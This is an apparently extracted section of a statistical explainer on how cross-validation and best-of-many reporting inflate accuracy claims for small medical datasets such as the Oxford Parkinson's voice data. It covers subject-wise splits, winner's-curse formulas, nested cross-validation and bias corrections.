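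In the simulation, the team measured each model's true error by testing it on ten more simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, and the record-wise estimate was far too low, especially when there were few people. In the review, 28 of 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions had split their data record-wise. Among the 47 papers that reported a usable figure, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13.0% with subject-wise splits. The papers studied different problems, so this comparison is only suggestive.

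*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains three responses: one by Max Little, who had donated the Oxford dataset, one by Gaël Varoquaux, who works on brain imaging, and one by Saeb's team.

Little objected that standard cross-validation theory requires training and test data to come from the same distribution. Speech features often cluster by speaker, so removing a whole speaker breaks this requirement. The training data then lack part of the pattern the model needs, so the model may underfit and the subject-wise score would be too low. He also did not accept that recordings of one person are dependent. In a set of Parkinson's speech recordings, he found an average serial correlation within speakers of only 0.06.

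That figure, which concerns the e terms in the notation above, shows whether an unusually high value for a speaker tends to be followed by another. A model recognises speakers by their different averages, the μ terms, and Little's own data showed large differences between speakers. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated the kind of data Little described, with 20 people, independent recordings around each person's average, and no effect of disease. A record-wise split gave an AUC of 0.89, although no model could have beaten 0.5 on new people.

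Underfitting is a weak argument for record-wise splits in a diagnostic test, although it does happen. A model trained on too few people to work on a new person will also fail in a clinic, so the low score is a correct warning. Chaibub Neto and colleagues saw signs of underfitting when they tried to detect Parkinson's from how 22 people tapped on a phone screen, and these largely disappeared with 290 people.

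Varoquaux argued that the intended use should determine the split. If doctors will use a model on new patients, it has to be tested on people who are absent from the training data. If it will follow a known patient over time, it should be tested on that patient's later measurements, and if it will move to another hospital, on data from hospitals that weren't used in training. Saeb's team agreed that tracking a patient requires data from that patient, but pointed out that a record-wise split is wrong even there, because it lets the model use later recordings to predict earlier ones. For diagnosing new patients, the intended use in most papers on the Oxford dataset, Varoquaux's rule leads to a subject-wise split.

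Little's warning that a subject-wise split can give false confidence is better supported. A model that picks up an age difference between patients and healthy people will also score well on new people from the same study. Brenner, van Alen and colleagues, in *Classification of Parkinson's Disease from Voice*, found evidence of this in the mPower data. Their support vector machine scored 83.17% with a record-wise split and 71.29% with a subject-wise one. When they removed half of the data to balance age and gender, the score fell to 61.35%, whereas removing a random half left it at 70.19%. The same step also balanced the numbers of patients and healthy people, which by itself makes high accuracy harder to reach, so age and gender may not explain the whole drop. The patients and healthy people in the Oxford dataset also differ in age and sex, and no way of splitting the data corrects for that.

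Varoquaux also advised against leaving out one case at a time and recommended test sets of 10% to 20% of the data. For the Oxford dataset, that would be three to six people, perhaps one of them healthy.

### A recent test on nine people

*Stacked Ensemble Learning for Classification of Parkinson's Disease Using Telemonitoring Vocal Features* (Omodunbi, Olawade and colleagues, 2025) describes a subject-wise split of the Oxford dataset, with 22 people for training and 9 for testing. The model, which combined the predictions of four algorithms, classified 84.7% of the test recordings correctly. By majority vote over each person's recordings, it classified 7 of the 9 people correctly (77.8%). The best single algorithm, nearest neighbours, got 6 people right (66.7%), so the difference of 11 percentage points comes from one person.

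The model classified seven of the nine people correctly, including six of the seven patients and one of the two healthy people. Labelling everyone Parkinsonian would also have been right for seven people. The model's balanced accuracy was 68%. The 95% Wilson interval for 7 out of 9 runs from 45% to 94%, which is too wide to show whether the test is useful.

The team may also not have kept each person's recordings on one side of the split throughout. The text describes a subject-wise split, but the algorithm, as the paper lists it step by step, first adds synthetic recordings to balance the two groups and then splits the data at random by row. The paper also attributes 14 test recordings to the two healthy people, but each of the eight healthy people in the dataset made only six. If the team ran the algorithm as listed, even the 84.7% includes leakage.

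## Why the best of many scores is too high

A subject-wise split gives a roughly fair score for one model that a team fixed in advance. If a hundred teams each test such a model on the same 31 people, all hundred scores can be fair and the highest of them still far too high. Each score has two parts, the model's true performance θ and a chance error ε that depends on which people happen to be in the test data:

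$$\text{score}_j = \theta_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Over many samples of people, the error in any one model's score would average zero, but the error in the winning score would average more than zero. This is because a model with a lucky score is more likely to come first, as with the sleep clinic's eight versions. The winning score's average error is its optimistic bias.

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023, last revised September 2026) illustrates the effect with models that predict the flips of a fair coin. Each model has a true accuracy of 50%. Of the 1,048,576 ways to be right or wrong on 20 flips, 211 have at most two mistakes, so any one model has a probability of about 0.0002 of scoring at least 90%. With 1,000 independent models, the probability that none of them scores that high is 0.9998 to the power 1,000, or about 0.82, so the probability that at least one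 does is about 0.18. Anyone who heard only about that model might think it could predict coin flips.

### From one score to the highest of many

Let F(x) be the chance that a single model gets at most x of the n test examples right. The best of m models gets at most x right only if all m of them do. If the models are independent and equally good, these chances multiply:

$$P(\text{best} \le x) = F(x)^m$$

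A number slightly below 1 becomes small when raised to a high power. A score that one model would rarely exceed is thus a score that the best of a hundred will probably exceed. The expected number of correct answers for the best model follows from adding up these chances:

$$E[\text{best}] = n - \sum_{x=0}^{n-1} F(x)^m$$

If the errors are normally distributed with standard error σ, the excess is σ times the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. No simple formula gives that maximum for every m, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it. The table below compares some of the values with an upper bound, √(2 ln m).

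| Models (m) | Expected excess, in standard errors | Upper limit, √(2 ln m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.26 |

The first ten models produce most of the excess, 1.54 standard errors. Testing 100 models instead of ten adds less than one more standard error.

de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, derive a limit of this kind in a few lines. For any positive number t, the largest error cannot exceed (1/t) ln Σ exp(tεⱼ), because the sum includes the term for the largest error. Now take averages on both sides. Moving the average inside the logarithm can only raise the right-hand side, and for a normal error the average of exp(tε) is exp(t²σ²/2). This gives

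$$E[\max_j \varepsilon_j] \le \frac{\ln m}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln m)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln m). The argument treats each error separately, so the limit holds even if the models are not independent. It also holds for counts of correct answers if the true accuracy is at least 50%, because such counts then have a thinner upper tail than the normal curve.

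### One hundred models and 31 people

Suppose 100 independent models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, are tested on 31 people. On average, a model gets 24.8 people right. The chances for the highest scores are:

| Correct out of 31 | Chance that one model gets at most this many | Chance that the best of 100 gets at most this many |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.893 | 0.00001 |
| 28 | 0.963 | 0.022 |
| 29 | 0.991 | 0.419 |
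| 30 | 0.999 | 0.906 |
| 31 | 1 | 1 |

The best model has a 9% chance of getting all 31 people right, a 49% chance of getting exactly 30 right, and a 40% chance of getting exactly 29 right. The expected best is 31 − (0.906 + 0.419 + 0.022), or about 29.7 people, where the subtracted terms are the probabilities that the best model gets fewer than 31, 30 and 29 right. That is an accuracy of 96%, although no model in the group would get more than 80% on new people. The expected best is 28.0 people (90%) with only ten models and 30.6 (99%) with 1,000.

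More test people reduce the excess, as they reduce the standard error:

| Test people | Standard error | Expected best of 100 | Excess | Excess by the normal approximation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 7.2 points | 95.7% | 15.7 points | 18.0 points | 21.8 points |
| 310 | 2.3 points | 85.5% | 5.5 points | 5.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 3,100 | 0.7 points | 81.8% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

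For 31 people, the upper limit is correct but useless because it allows an accuracy of 101.8%. The normal approximation is also too high because it ignores that nobody can get more than 31 people right. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) reports the same problem with real models. The typical excess was 60% of what the normal approximation predicted in the smallest tests, which had 16 examples in total, and 96% in tests with 1,024 examples.

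The calculation counts people, but most papers on the Oxford dataset count recordings. The dataset's 195 recordings carry as much information as 31 to 195 independent ones, so the best score among 100 such models would be roughly 7 to 16 points too high. Switching to balanced accuracy would not help, because half of that score depends on the 8 healthy people. For a model that is right 80% of the time in both groups, this raises the standard error to 8.2 points.

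### Models that fail on the same people

In this calculation, independence means that knowing one model got a person wrong doesn't help predict whether another model will too. Real models are rarely independent in this way. Most are likely to misclassify a patient with mild symptoms and an ordinary voice, and few will misclassify a patient with a severe tremor.

The simplest way to allow for this is to assume normal errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair of models. Each error then splits into a part that all the models share and a part of the model's own, a step that *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) uses to find the maximum of such variables:

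$$\varepsilon_j = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,\xi_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j\right)$$

The ξ terms are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The shared part, ξ₀, raises or lowers every score equally, so it does not affect which model scores highest, and it averages zero. Only the models' own parts contribute to the expected excess, which is therefore multiplied by √(1−ρ).

| Correlation between models | Factor | Excess for 100 models and 31 people (normal approximation) | Independent models with the same excess |
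|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18.0 points | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 12.7 points | about 16 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 9.9 points | about 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 5.7 points | 2 or 3 |

Because of the square root, the excess shrinks slowly as the correlation rises. Even at a correlation of 0.9, testing a hundred models on 31 people produces an excess of more than five points.

The shared part of the error averages zero only over many samples of people, and a benchmark dataset is one fixed sample. If its 31 people happen to be unusually easy to classify, every model tested on them scores too high by the same amount, and comparing the models with each other won't reveal it.

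Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect of sharing test questions among eight configurations of one language model, with a budget of 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the largest chance error among them averaged 5.2 points. When each configuration answered 8 questions of its own, the largest error averaged 24.1 points, 4.7 times as much. Cutting the number of questions per configuration to an eighth would alone multiply the error by √8, or 2.8. Under the formula above, a correlation of roughly 0.6 between configurations on shared questions accounts for the rest.

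### Models that differ in skill

When all models are equally good, the luckiest one wins. If some models are better than others, a good model with moderate luck can beat a poor one with great luck, so the winner's chance error can be smaller than the largest in the group. Real differences in skill can therefore reduce the expected excess but not increase it. De la Pena and colleagues prove this for the excess over the best model's true performance, and show that this excess disappears as the test data grow if one model is truly better than all the others.

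Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in business decisions, where a manager picks the option with the highest estimated value. They simulated a choice among three options and later corrected an error in their figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). In the corrected figures, when the three options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard errors on average. The shortfall drops to 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard error, and to 0.21 when they differ by two. The original paper had shown a much faster decline, to 0.22 at a difference of one standard error.

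On a small dataset of 31 people, one standard error is 7 points of accuracy, so even if three models had true accuracies of 73%, 80% and 87%, the top model's score would exceed its true accuracy by about 4 points on average.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for larger groups. Suppose the models' true accuracies follow a normal distribution, and let λ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in skill. Only a share λ of the winner's lead over the average model is then real, and the expected excess is √(1−λ) times what it would be for equally good models. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points around 80%, λ is 0.15 with 31 test people and 0.95 with 3,100. Skill differences then cut the excess by about 8% in the small test and by more than three quarters in the large one. The excess is therefore larger on a small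 benchmark both because chance errors are larger and because skill differences reduce the excess less.

### Why 100 published models are not 100 independent draws

The figure of 96% for 100 models on 31 people illustrates the mechanism, but it doesn't justify subtracting 16 points from the published record on the Oxford dataset, because published models differ from the calculation in ways that could make the inflation larger or smaller.

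Models tested on the same dataset often resemble each other, which makes the best score less inflated than it would be if they were unrelated. Teams working on the Oxford dataset start from the same 22 features, train on mostly the same recordings and choose from a short list of popular algorithms, often support vector machines or nearest neighbours. Evidence from another field suggests that such models make similar errors. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) compared models that predict how much work a software project will take, on three public datasets. The errors of different models had correlations between 0.54 and 0.97, which the paper links to shared predictors and training data. On the one dataset that also recorded a person's first estimate, the errors in that estimate had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.34 with the models' errors. These models predict a quantity,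 so the figures may not apply directly to diagnoses.

Models built in similar ways can still score differently. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined groups of medical-image classifiers whose performance was statistically indistinguishable. In one group, where every model used the same type of neural network on breast ultrasound images, accuracy differed by up to 16% on the available data. In these groups, the models that did well on the validation data often did worse on the test data.

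Viakhirev and colleagues measured the excess directly on two small UCI datasets, scoring eight classifiers on the same random test of 64 examples. The winner's score exceeded its true accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on a dataset that identifies wines by their chemistry and 1.2 points on a breast cancer dataset. For eight independent models that all have a true accuracy of 95%, the normal approximation gives an excess of about 3.9 points. The measured excess was less than half that because the classifiers' scores were correlated and their true accuracies differed. Both problems were easy, with every classifier above 92% accuracy, and the team trained each classifier only once.

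Other research habits raise the excess above the calculated value. A published model is usually the best of many that its team tried, so a hundred papers may represent many thousands of attempts. Ma and colleagues, for example, searched 961 combinations of settings for each kernel. But most of these attempts are near copies of one another, and the excess grows slowly with their number. Even going from 100 to 1,000 independent models raises it by less than 30%. Adaptive reuse and selective publication raise the excess further, because the formula assumes that each model was developed without using earlier results on the same test data and that unsuccessful models are counted too.

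Nobody knows the correlation between the models on the Oxford dataset, because papers publish one overall accuracy and rarely list which recordings the model got wrong. Anyone could calculate the correlation from such lists.

### The best score and the best model

Møllersen and Holsbø argue that when researchers speak of the state of the art, they confuse the best observed score with the expected performance of the best model. The first is the highest score that any model in a group achieves on a particular test set. The second is how well the truly best model in the group would do on new data. Researchers report the first as an estimate of the second, but on average it is too high. The top-scoring model may also not be the best one, in which case its performance on new data will be lower than the best model's.

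A set of simulations tested how large the gap can be with 1,000 models and 3,000 test examples, setting the expected performance of the best model at 90%. In half of the simulations all models were equally good, and in the other half their true accuracies varied over a range of 2.5 points.

| Simulated models | Average best score | Standard deviation of the best score | Upper end of the 95% range |
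|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 91.73% | 0.18 points | 92.13% |
| Different skill, independent | 91.29% | 0.21 points | 91.77% |
| Equally good, correlated | 91.40% | 0.35 points | 92.07% |
| Different skill, correlated | 91.01% | 0.36 points | 91.73% |

Each of these more realistic assumptions lowers the average excess, and together they lower it from 1.73 points to 1.01. Correlation also nearly doubles the standard deviation of the best score, because the models' scores now tend to be too high or too low together. For equally good models, the upper end of the range hardly changes, so a badly inflated record is about as likely as before.

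To simulate correlated models, Møllersen and Holsbø used data on image classifiers. Pairs of these classifiers gave the same result on 85% of images, at an average accuracy of 75.6%. Møllersen and Holsbø derive a correlation of 0.36 from these numbers, but the formula they print gives 0.59. With a correlation of 0.59, the excess for equally good models would fall from 1.73 points to about 1.1, rather than to 1.40, so their simulation probably makes the models too independent.

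The number of test examples made more difference than the number of models. With 1,000 equally good, independent models and 3,000 test examples, the average best score was 91.73%. Reducing the number of models to 100 lowered it to 91.35%, while reducing the number of test examples to 1,000 instead raised it to 92.94%. The inflation is worse for rare diseases. In a simulation where only 51 of the 3,000 examples were positive, 1,000 independent models with a true AUC of 0.90 had an average best score of 0.956.

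An inflated record can also make a better model look worse. Møllersen and Holsbø consider a new model with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, just high enough to count as significantly better than 90% in an ordinary comparison of two models. It reaches the old group's average best score of 91.73% only one time in ten, so a researcher who compares it with that record will usually conclude that the better model is worse.

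On a dataset of 31 people, even a much better new model will usually fail to beat the record. If the record is the best score from 100 independent models with a true accuracy of 80%, a new model with a true accuracy of 90% has a 9% chance of beating it and a 16% chance of tying with it. A team that fails to match a published score of 97% on such a dataset has learned very little about its model, and it has a strong incentive to keep adjusting the model until the score goes up.

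### Correcting the winning score

If a full list of scores is available, a statistician can estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck. The usual approach is shrinkage, which pulls every score towards a common value and pulls harder when chance alone could explain most of the spread. Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian version of it for business decisions. Møllersen and Holsbø adapt the James-Stein estimator, a classic shrinkage formula:

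$$\theta'_j = w + \left(1-\frac{(m-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_k(\hat\theta_k-w)^2}\right)_{+}(\hat\theta_j-w)$$

Here θ̂ⱼ is the observed score of model j, σ is the standard error of a single score, and w is the value towards which all scores move. The plus sign replaces a negative factor with zero, so that no score moves past w.

The usual choice for w is the average score. In the simulations, this gave the correct 90% for equally good models, but for models of different skill it gave about 88.75%, which is the group's average rather than the accuracy of its best model. Møllersen and Holsbø therefore treat the shrunken scores as the models' true accuracies, calculate the best score such a group would be expected to achieve, and adjust w until that expected score matches the best observed score. The highest shrunken score is then their estimate of the best model's performance.

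They applied the method to a 2024 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, in which 3,558 teams predicted people's obesity risk from synthetic data. The test data had 13,840 examples, and the winner scored 0.9116. The 95% confidence interval around that score, taken alone, contained the scores of 921 teams. As a check, the researchers assumed that every team's observed score was its true accuracy. Under that assumption, the expected best score in a repeat of the contest would be 0.9159, with a 95% range that starts at 0.9128, above the winner's score. The observed scores are therefore probably more spread out than the true accuracies. The corrected value for the best model was 0.9050.

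The correction is only 0.66 points, but about a quarter of the teams had scored above 0.9050. The leaderboard could not separate hundreds of them from the winner, even though its test set was more than 400 times as large as one with 31 people.

The formula goes wrong when the top score is a true outlier. In a contest to recognise diseases of cassava leaves, the winner scored 0.9132 and the second team 0.9043, on about 15,000 images. Such a lead is unlikely to be luck. The formula would still cut the winning score to 0.8943, and Møllersen and Holsbø say it is unsuitable in this case. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) provides a better method for this situation. It builds a confidence interval for the winner that allows for close competitors, and as the winner's lead grows, the interval approaches the ordinary one for a single model.

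In a competition to detect melanoma, the correction lowered the best AUC from 0.949 to 0.899, a value that almost two thirds of the teams had exceeded. This correction was probably too large, because the calculation treated the teams as independent although they had trained on the same images and often started from the same networks. In the simulations, the correction was too small. It removed between a quarter and just over half of the excess, leaving the scores 0.5 to 1.25 points above the true 90%.

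Every version of the correction needs the scores of the losing models as well as the winner's. A competition lists them on its leaderboard. For the Oxford dataset, they are scattered across hundreds of papers that split the data differently, and many teams never published theirs. Journals and authors have already selected the published scores for high values, so shrinking only those scores would still leave the corrected best score too high.

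## Choosing features and settings by cross-validation

Many teams score many combinations of features, algorithm and settings by cross-validation and report the best score as the winner's accuracy, as Ma and colleagues did in 2014. These teams also have the losing scores from the same study, but make no use of them.

### Why cross-validation does not prevent the bias

In cross-validation, each model predicts diagnoses only for people outside its training data, so each variant's score is fair on its own. But the researcher chooses between variants by comparing their predictions for everyone in the dataset, so everyone's diagnosis plays a part in the choice.

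Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the resulting bias on simulated data. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal groups and 6,000 random numbers per sample to represent gene activity. Both groups had the same distribution, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. They used two algorithms. Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the group with the nearest average and gives little weight to genes that barely differ between the groups. They tuned its one setting by 10-fold cross-validation. They tuned the two settings of the other algorithm, a support vector machine, by cross-validation that left out one sample at a time. They then tested each tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples.

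| Algorithm | Average cross-validated error of the winner | Average true error | Datasets where the winner's cross-validated error was below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 18.5% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% |

On about one dataset in five, a team following this procedure would have reported an accuracy above 70% for a classifier that was no better than chance.

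Smaller training sets lower the score slightly. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) note in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* that the optimistic error outweighs this effect when a team uses many folds and tries many variants. They simulated datasets of 20 to 1,000 examples with 50 to 2,000 variants. The winning score was too high in every setting, by as much as 17 points of accuracy, and the size of the error depended more on the number of examples than on the number of variants. They also cite earlier experiments on real datasets with fewer than 100 examples, in which the winning variant's AUC was often 0.05 to 0.10 too high.

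### Selecting features before splitting the data

Varma and Simon's support vector machine used only three genes, which they selected again each time they left out a sample. Many teams instead select features once, using the whole dataset, and cross-validate only the classifier, which can inflate the score much more.

In the simulated gene data, each gene's activity has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between the averages of two groups of 20 has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.32. No gene truly differs between the groups, but for about nine of the 6,000, the group averages will differ by more than one standard deviation by chance. In a separate simulation, Varma and Simon gave ten genes a real difference of exactly one standard deviation. With only 40 samples, a researcher would find the nine chance differences about as convincing as the ten real ones.

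If the researcher selects genes before splitting the data, the selected genes separate the groups by chance in all 40 samples, including those in every test fold, so the classifier predicts the test samples well. If the researcher selects genes using only the training part of each split, a gene that separates the training samples by chance has no tendency to separate the test samples, and the error stays near 50%.

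Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed the effect in real data used for cancer diagnosis. The book chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* summarises their results. They reanalysed another team's work on fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 genes. That team had used all the samples to discard the least useful genes step by step, and reported leave-one-out errors close to zero. When Ambroise and McLachlan kept some samples out of the gene selection and tested on those, the error was 15 to 20 points higher. In one case, the original procedure still gave an error of zero after they scrambled the diagnoses.

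The Oxford voice dataset has only 22 features, several of them near-duplicates, so there are fewer accidental patterns to find. But selecting features on all the data still gives an unfair score.

### How tuning can make a model worse

Selection can also damage the model itself. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each, with two features and two groups. They trained kernel ridge regression, a close relative of the support vector machine, with one setting for each feature and a third that controlled how closely the model followed the training data. A program adjusted the three settings step by step to reduce the error in four-fold cross-validation.

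Averaged over the 1,000 datasets, the cross-validated error kept falling throughout the tuning. The true error also fell at first, but after about 30 to 40 steps it began to rise. From then on, the program was fitting the settings to chance patterns in the 64 cases. Cawley and Talbot could see the rise because they had generated the data and could therefore calculate the true error. A team with real data would see only the cross-validated error falling and would have no reason to stop.

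They also compared two versions of the algorithm on 13 benchmark datasets from the UCI archive. The simple version had two settings, and the flexible version had one per feature plus one more. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible version could not do worse. The table gives five of the results, and its last column compares the two versions on leave-one-out error, which the program was set to minimise.

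| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Test error, simple version | Test error, flexible version | Leave-one-out squared error of the flexible version, relative to the simple one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 170 | 13 | 16.7% | 22.8% | 13% lower |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 9 | 26.7% | 28.8% | 5% lower |
| Waveform | 400 | 21 | 9.8% | 11.8% | 8% lower |
| German | 700 | 20 | 23.5% | 25.8% | 3% lower |
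| Image | 1,300 | 18 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 40% lower |

On the heart data, a team choosing by leave-one-out error would have picked the flexible version and misclassified six more patients per hundred. The flexible version was significantly better on only one of the 13 datasets, the image data, which had the most training examples.

Cawley and Talbot then measured the bias from two common shortcuts. In one, a researcher tunes the settings once on all the data, often in a "preliminary study", and then cross-validates with those settings. Compared with tuning separately in each fold, this lowered the estimated error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points (median 0.2). These figures come from tuning only two settings, mostly on datasets with hundreds of examples, so they give little indication of how large the bias is when a team searches over features using data from 31 people.

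The second shortcut was standard practice on these benchmarks, which come with up to 100 splits into training and test data. Researchers tuned on the first five splits and used the median of the resulting settings for every split. On the heart data, this lowered the reported error of kernel ridge regression from 16.7% to 15.7%. It also made this algorithm look significantly better than two others, although a fair comparison had found no significant difference.

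Using the same shortcut for every algorithm doesn't make the comparison fair. On the heart data, it made kernel ridge regression look 1.0 points better and a Gaussian process classifier only 0.3 points better. Reuse of test cases explains only part of this bias, because the bias persisted in synthetic data where no test case was used for tuning. Taking the median of five sets of settings makes them more stable, which hides how unreliable the tuning would be for someone with a single training set.

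### A search with 3,000 evaluations on 31 people

Yuan and colleagues (2026) used subject-wise folds on the Oxford dataset in *Toward Interpretable Voice-Based Parkinson’s Disease Screening*. Their model therefore could not score higher by recognising speakers from its training data, but its score still includes selection bias.

They used an optimiser, a program that searches for the best-scoring combination of features and algorithms. It starts with 30 candidates, each specifying which of the 22 features to use and which of five algorithms vote on the diagnosis. There are about 130 million such combinations. The program pairs the candidates at random, keeps the better one of each pair and moves the other towards it. It repeats this until it has made 3,000 evaluations, each a five-fold cross-validation on the same 31 people. It tries to minimise

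$$0.9\,(1-\text{balanced accuracy}) + 0.1\times\frac{\text{features used}}{22}$$

The result of each run is then the winning candidate's balanced accuracy. Yuan and colleagues write that the search objective and the headline metric "are one and the same". Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the average was 0.810 and the best was 0.858. Reporting the average avoids the extra luck of picking the best run, but each of the 20 scores is already the highest found in a long search.

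The size of this bias is unknown, and formulas that assume independent models would overestimate it. The team could estimate it by keeping a fifth of the people out of the search, scoring the selected model on them, and repeating this for each fifth. One run took between 1.7 and 5.8 hours, so the five extra searches would take at most about 9 to 29 hours.

The comparison with other optimisers has the same weakness. On the Oxford data, the paper's method came second of six, and the averages ranged from 0.787 to 0.815. These figures measure how well each optimiser raises the cross-validated score on these 31 people. Cawley and Talbot's experiment showed that this kind of score can keep improving while the model gets worse, so the best optimiser may not produce the best diagnostic test.

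The selected features varied widely between runs. Yuan and colleagues used the Kuncheva index to measure agreement between pairs of runs, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means identical selections. The index averaged 0.138. Pitch period entropy appeared in 75% of runs, compared with 22.5% expected by chance, but the run that scored 0.858 did not use it. Some disagreement is harmless, since near-duplicate features can replace each other. But all 20 runs used the same people, and agreement would probably be even weaker across different samples of people.

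The team warns against treating the features from any one run as a signature of the disease. They also say that both datasets are small and retrospective, that the scores do not estimate accuracy in future populations, and that the method needs external validation before anyone uses it for screening. The limitations they list do not include using the search score as the final result.

### Nested cross-validation

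The standard remedy is to repeat the entire selection inside each training part. Stone had described this by 1974 as "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice", according to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*. It is now called nested cross-validation. For a dataset with several recordings per person, it works as follows:

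1. Divide the people into K outer folds, keeping each person's recordings together.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Divide the remaining people into inner folds and cross-validate every variant on them, repeating its feature selection and scaling each time. Pick the variant with the best score.
4. Train that variant on all the remaining people and predict the diagnoses in the fold that was set aside.
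5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every outer fold has had its turn, and calculate the accuracy from these predictions.
6. To obtain a model for actual use, run the same selection once on everyone.

The winning variant may differ between outer folds, so the score describes the whole procedure of selecting and training a model. The final model from step 6 is one product of that procedure.

Tsamardinos and colleagues count the models for C variants, with the K − 1 folds left after step 2 serving as the inner folds. Each outer fold requires (K − 1)C models for the selection and one for the winner. The final selection requires KC models and one more, so the total is

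$$K\big[(K-1)C+1\big]+KC+1 = K^2C+K+1$$

With ten folds and the 961 pairs of settings that Ma and colleagues tried, nested cross-validation requires fitting 96,111 models, ten times as many as the 9,611 for ordinary cross-validation. This is rarely a serious obstacle with a table of 195 rows. Cawley and Talbot ran all their experiments on a single workstation and saw little reason to keep using biased shortcuts.

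Nested cross-validation removed the optimism in Varma and Simon's simulations. For shrunken centroids on data with no signal, it gave an average error of 54.2%, compared with a true error of 50%. Leaving out one sample from two equal groups leaves 19 from its group and 20 from the other, which tilts the classifier slightly towards the wrong answer. This is a more likely cause of the difference than the one Varma and Simon give, training on 39 samples instead of 40, because the number of training samples can't change the true error when there is no signal. On data with real differences between the groups, nested cross-validation gave an error of 35.3% for the support vector machine, compared with a true error of 32.0%.

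*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports that accuracy estimated by nested cross-validation stayed at chance level on random data at every sample size. An earlier study had attributed high accuracies on small random datasets to their size. In the paper's simulations, scores were too high only when the validation method mixed training and test data.

An unbiased score can still be far off for a particular dataset. With the Oxford dataset's 8 healthy people and 23 patients, a 95% range around a balanced accuracy of 80% spans roughly 64% to 96%. In five-fold nested cross-validation, each outer fold contains only one or two healthy people. The inner selection ranks the variants using only the six or seven healthy people who remain, so it may well pick a poor one.

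Tsamardinos and colleagues recommend repeating cross-validation with different random splits to reduce the variation caused by the split. Repetition cannot reduce the larger uncertainty from having so few people. A team that runs nested cross-validation for several sets of variants and reports only the highest result reintroduces the selection bias.

### Cheaper corrections

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009) proposed estimating the bias from scores that the team already has. Their method compares the overall winner's error in each fold with the lowest error that any variant achieved in that fold:

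$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[e_k(\text{winner})-\min_i e_k(i)\Big]$$

Here eₖ(i) is the error of variant i in fold k. The researcher adds the estimated bias to the winner's average error.

In the invented sleep clinic, the winner classified 33 of 40 people correctly, or 82.5%. Suppose it got 6, 7, 7, 7 and 6 right in the five folds, while the highest scores by any of the eight versions in those folds were 7, 8, 7, 7 and 7, or 36 in total. The estimated bias is the difference of 3 out of 40, or 7.5 points, and subtracting it gives a corrected accuracy of 75%.

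Tsamardinos and colleagues show that this method fails on small datasets, where correction is most needed. The corrected error always lies between the original error and twice that error, so the correction is tiny when the winner's error is close to zero. It could lower Ma and colleagues' accuracy of 99.49% to no less than 98.97%, even if the true accuracy were 80%. When each fold contains one person, some variant will almost always classify that person correctly, so the method doubles the winner's error whatever the real bias is. In simulations, the method corrected too little on average with 20 or 40 examples and too much with 60 or more.

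Bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation corrects the winning variant's score by repeating the selection many times. The researcher first cross-validates every variant and saves the predictions in a table with one row per example and one column per variant. They then draw rows at random with replacement, pick the variant that scores best on the drawn rows, and score it on the rows left out. The corrected score is the average over about 1,000 draws, and the spread of the results gives a confidence interval. The repeated draws don't require training any new models.

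In the simulations, this method gave lower scores than nested cross-validation, by 1.3 points on average and 3.4 points at worst, with 20 examples. Tsamardinos and colleagues also ran it on 1,060 small samples from nine real datasets, with 610 variants each. Its bias was generally low, like that of nested cross-validation, but varied between datasets.

For the Oxford dataset, a researcher would have to draw speakers with all their recordings, because drawing single recordings would put the same speaker in both groups of rows. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster version that draws whole folds. With subject-wise folds, this also keeps each speaker's recordings together, but five or ten folds allow few different draws.

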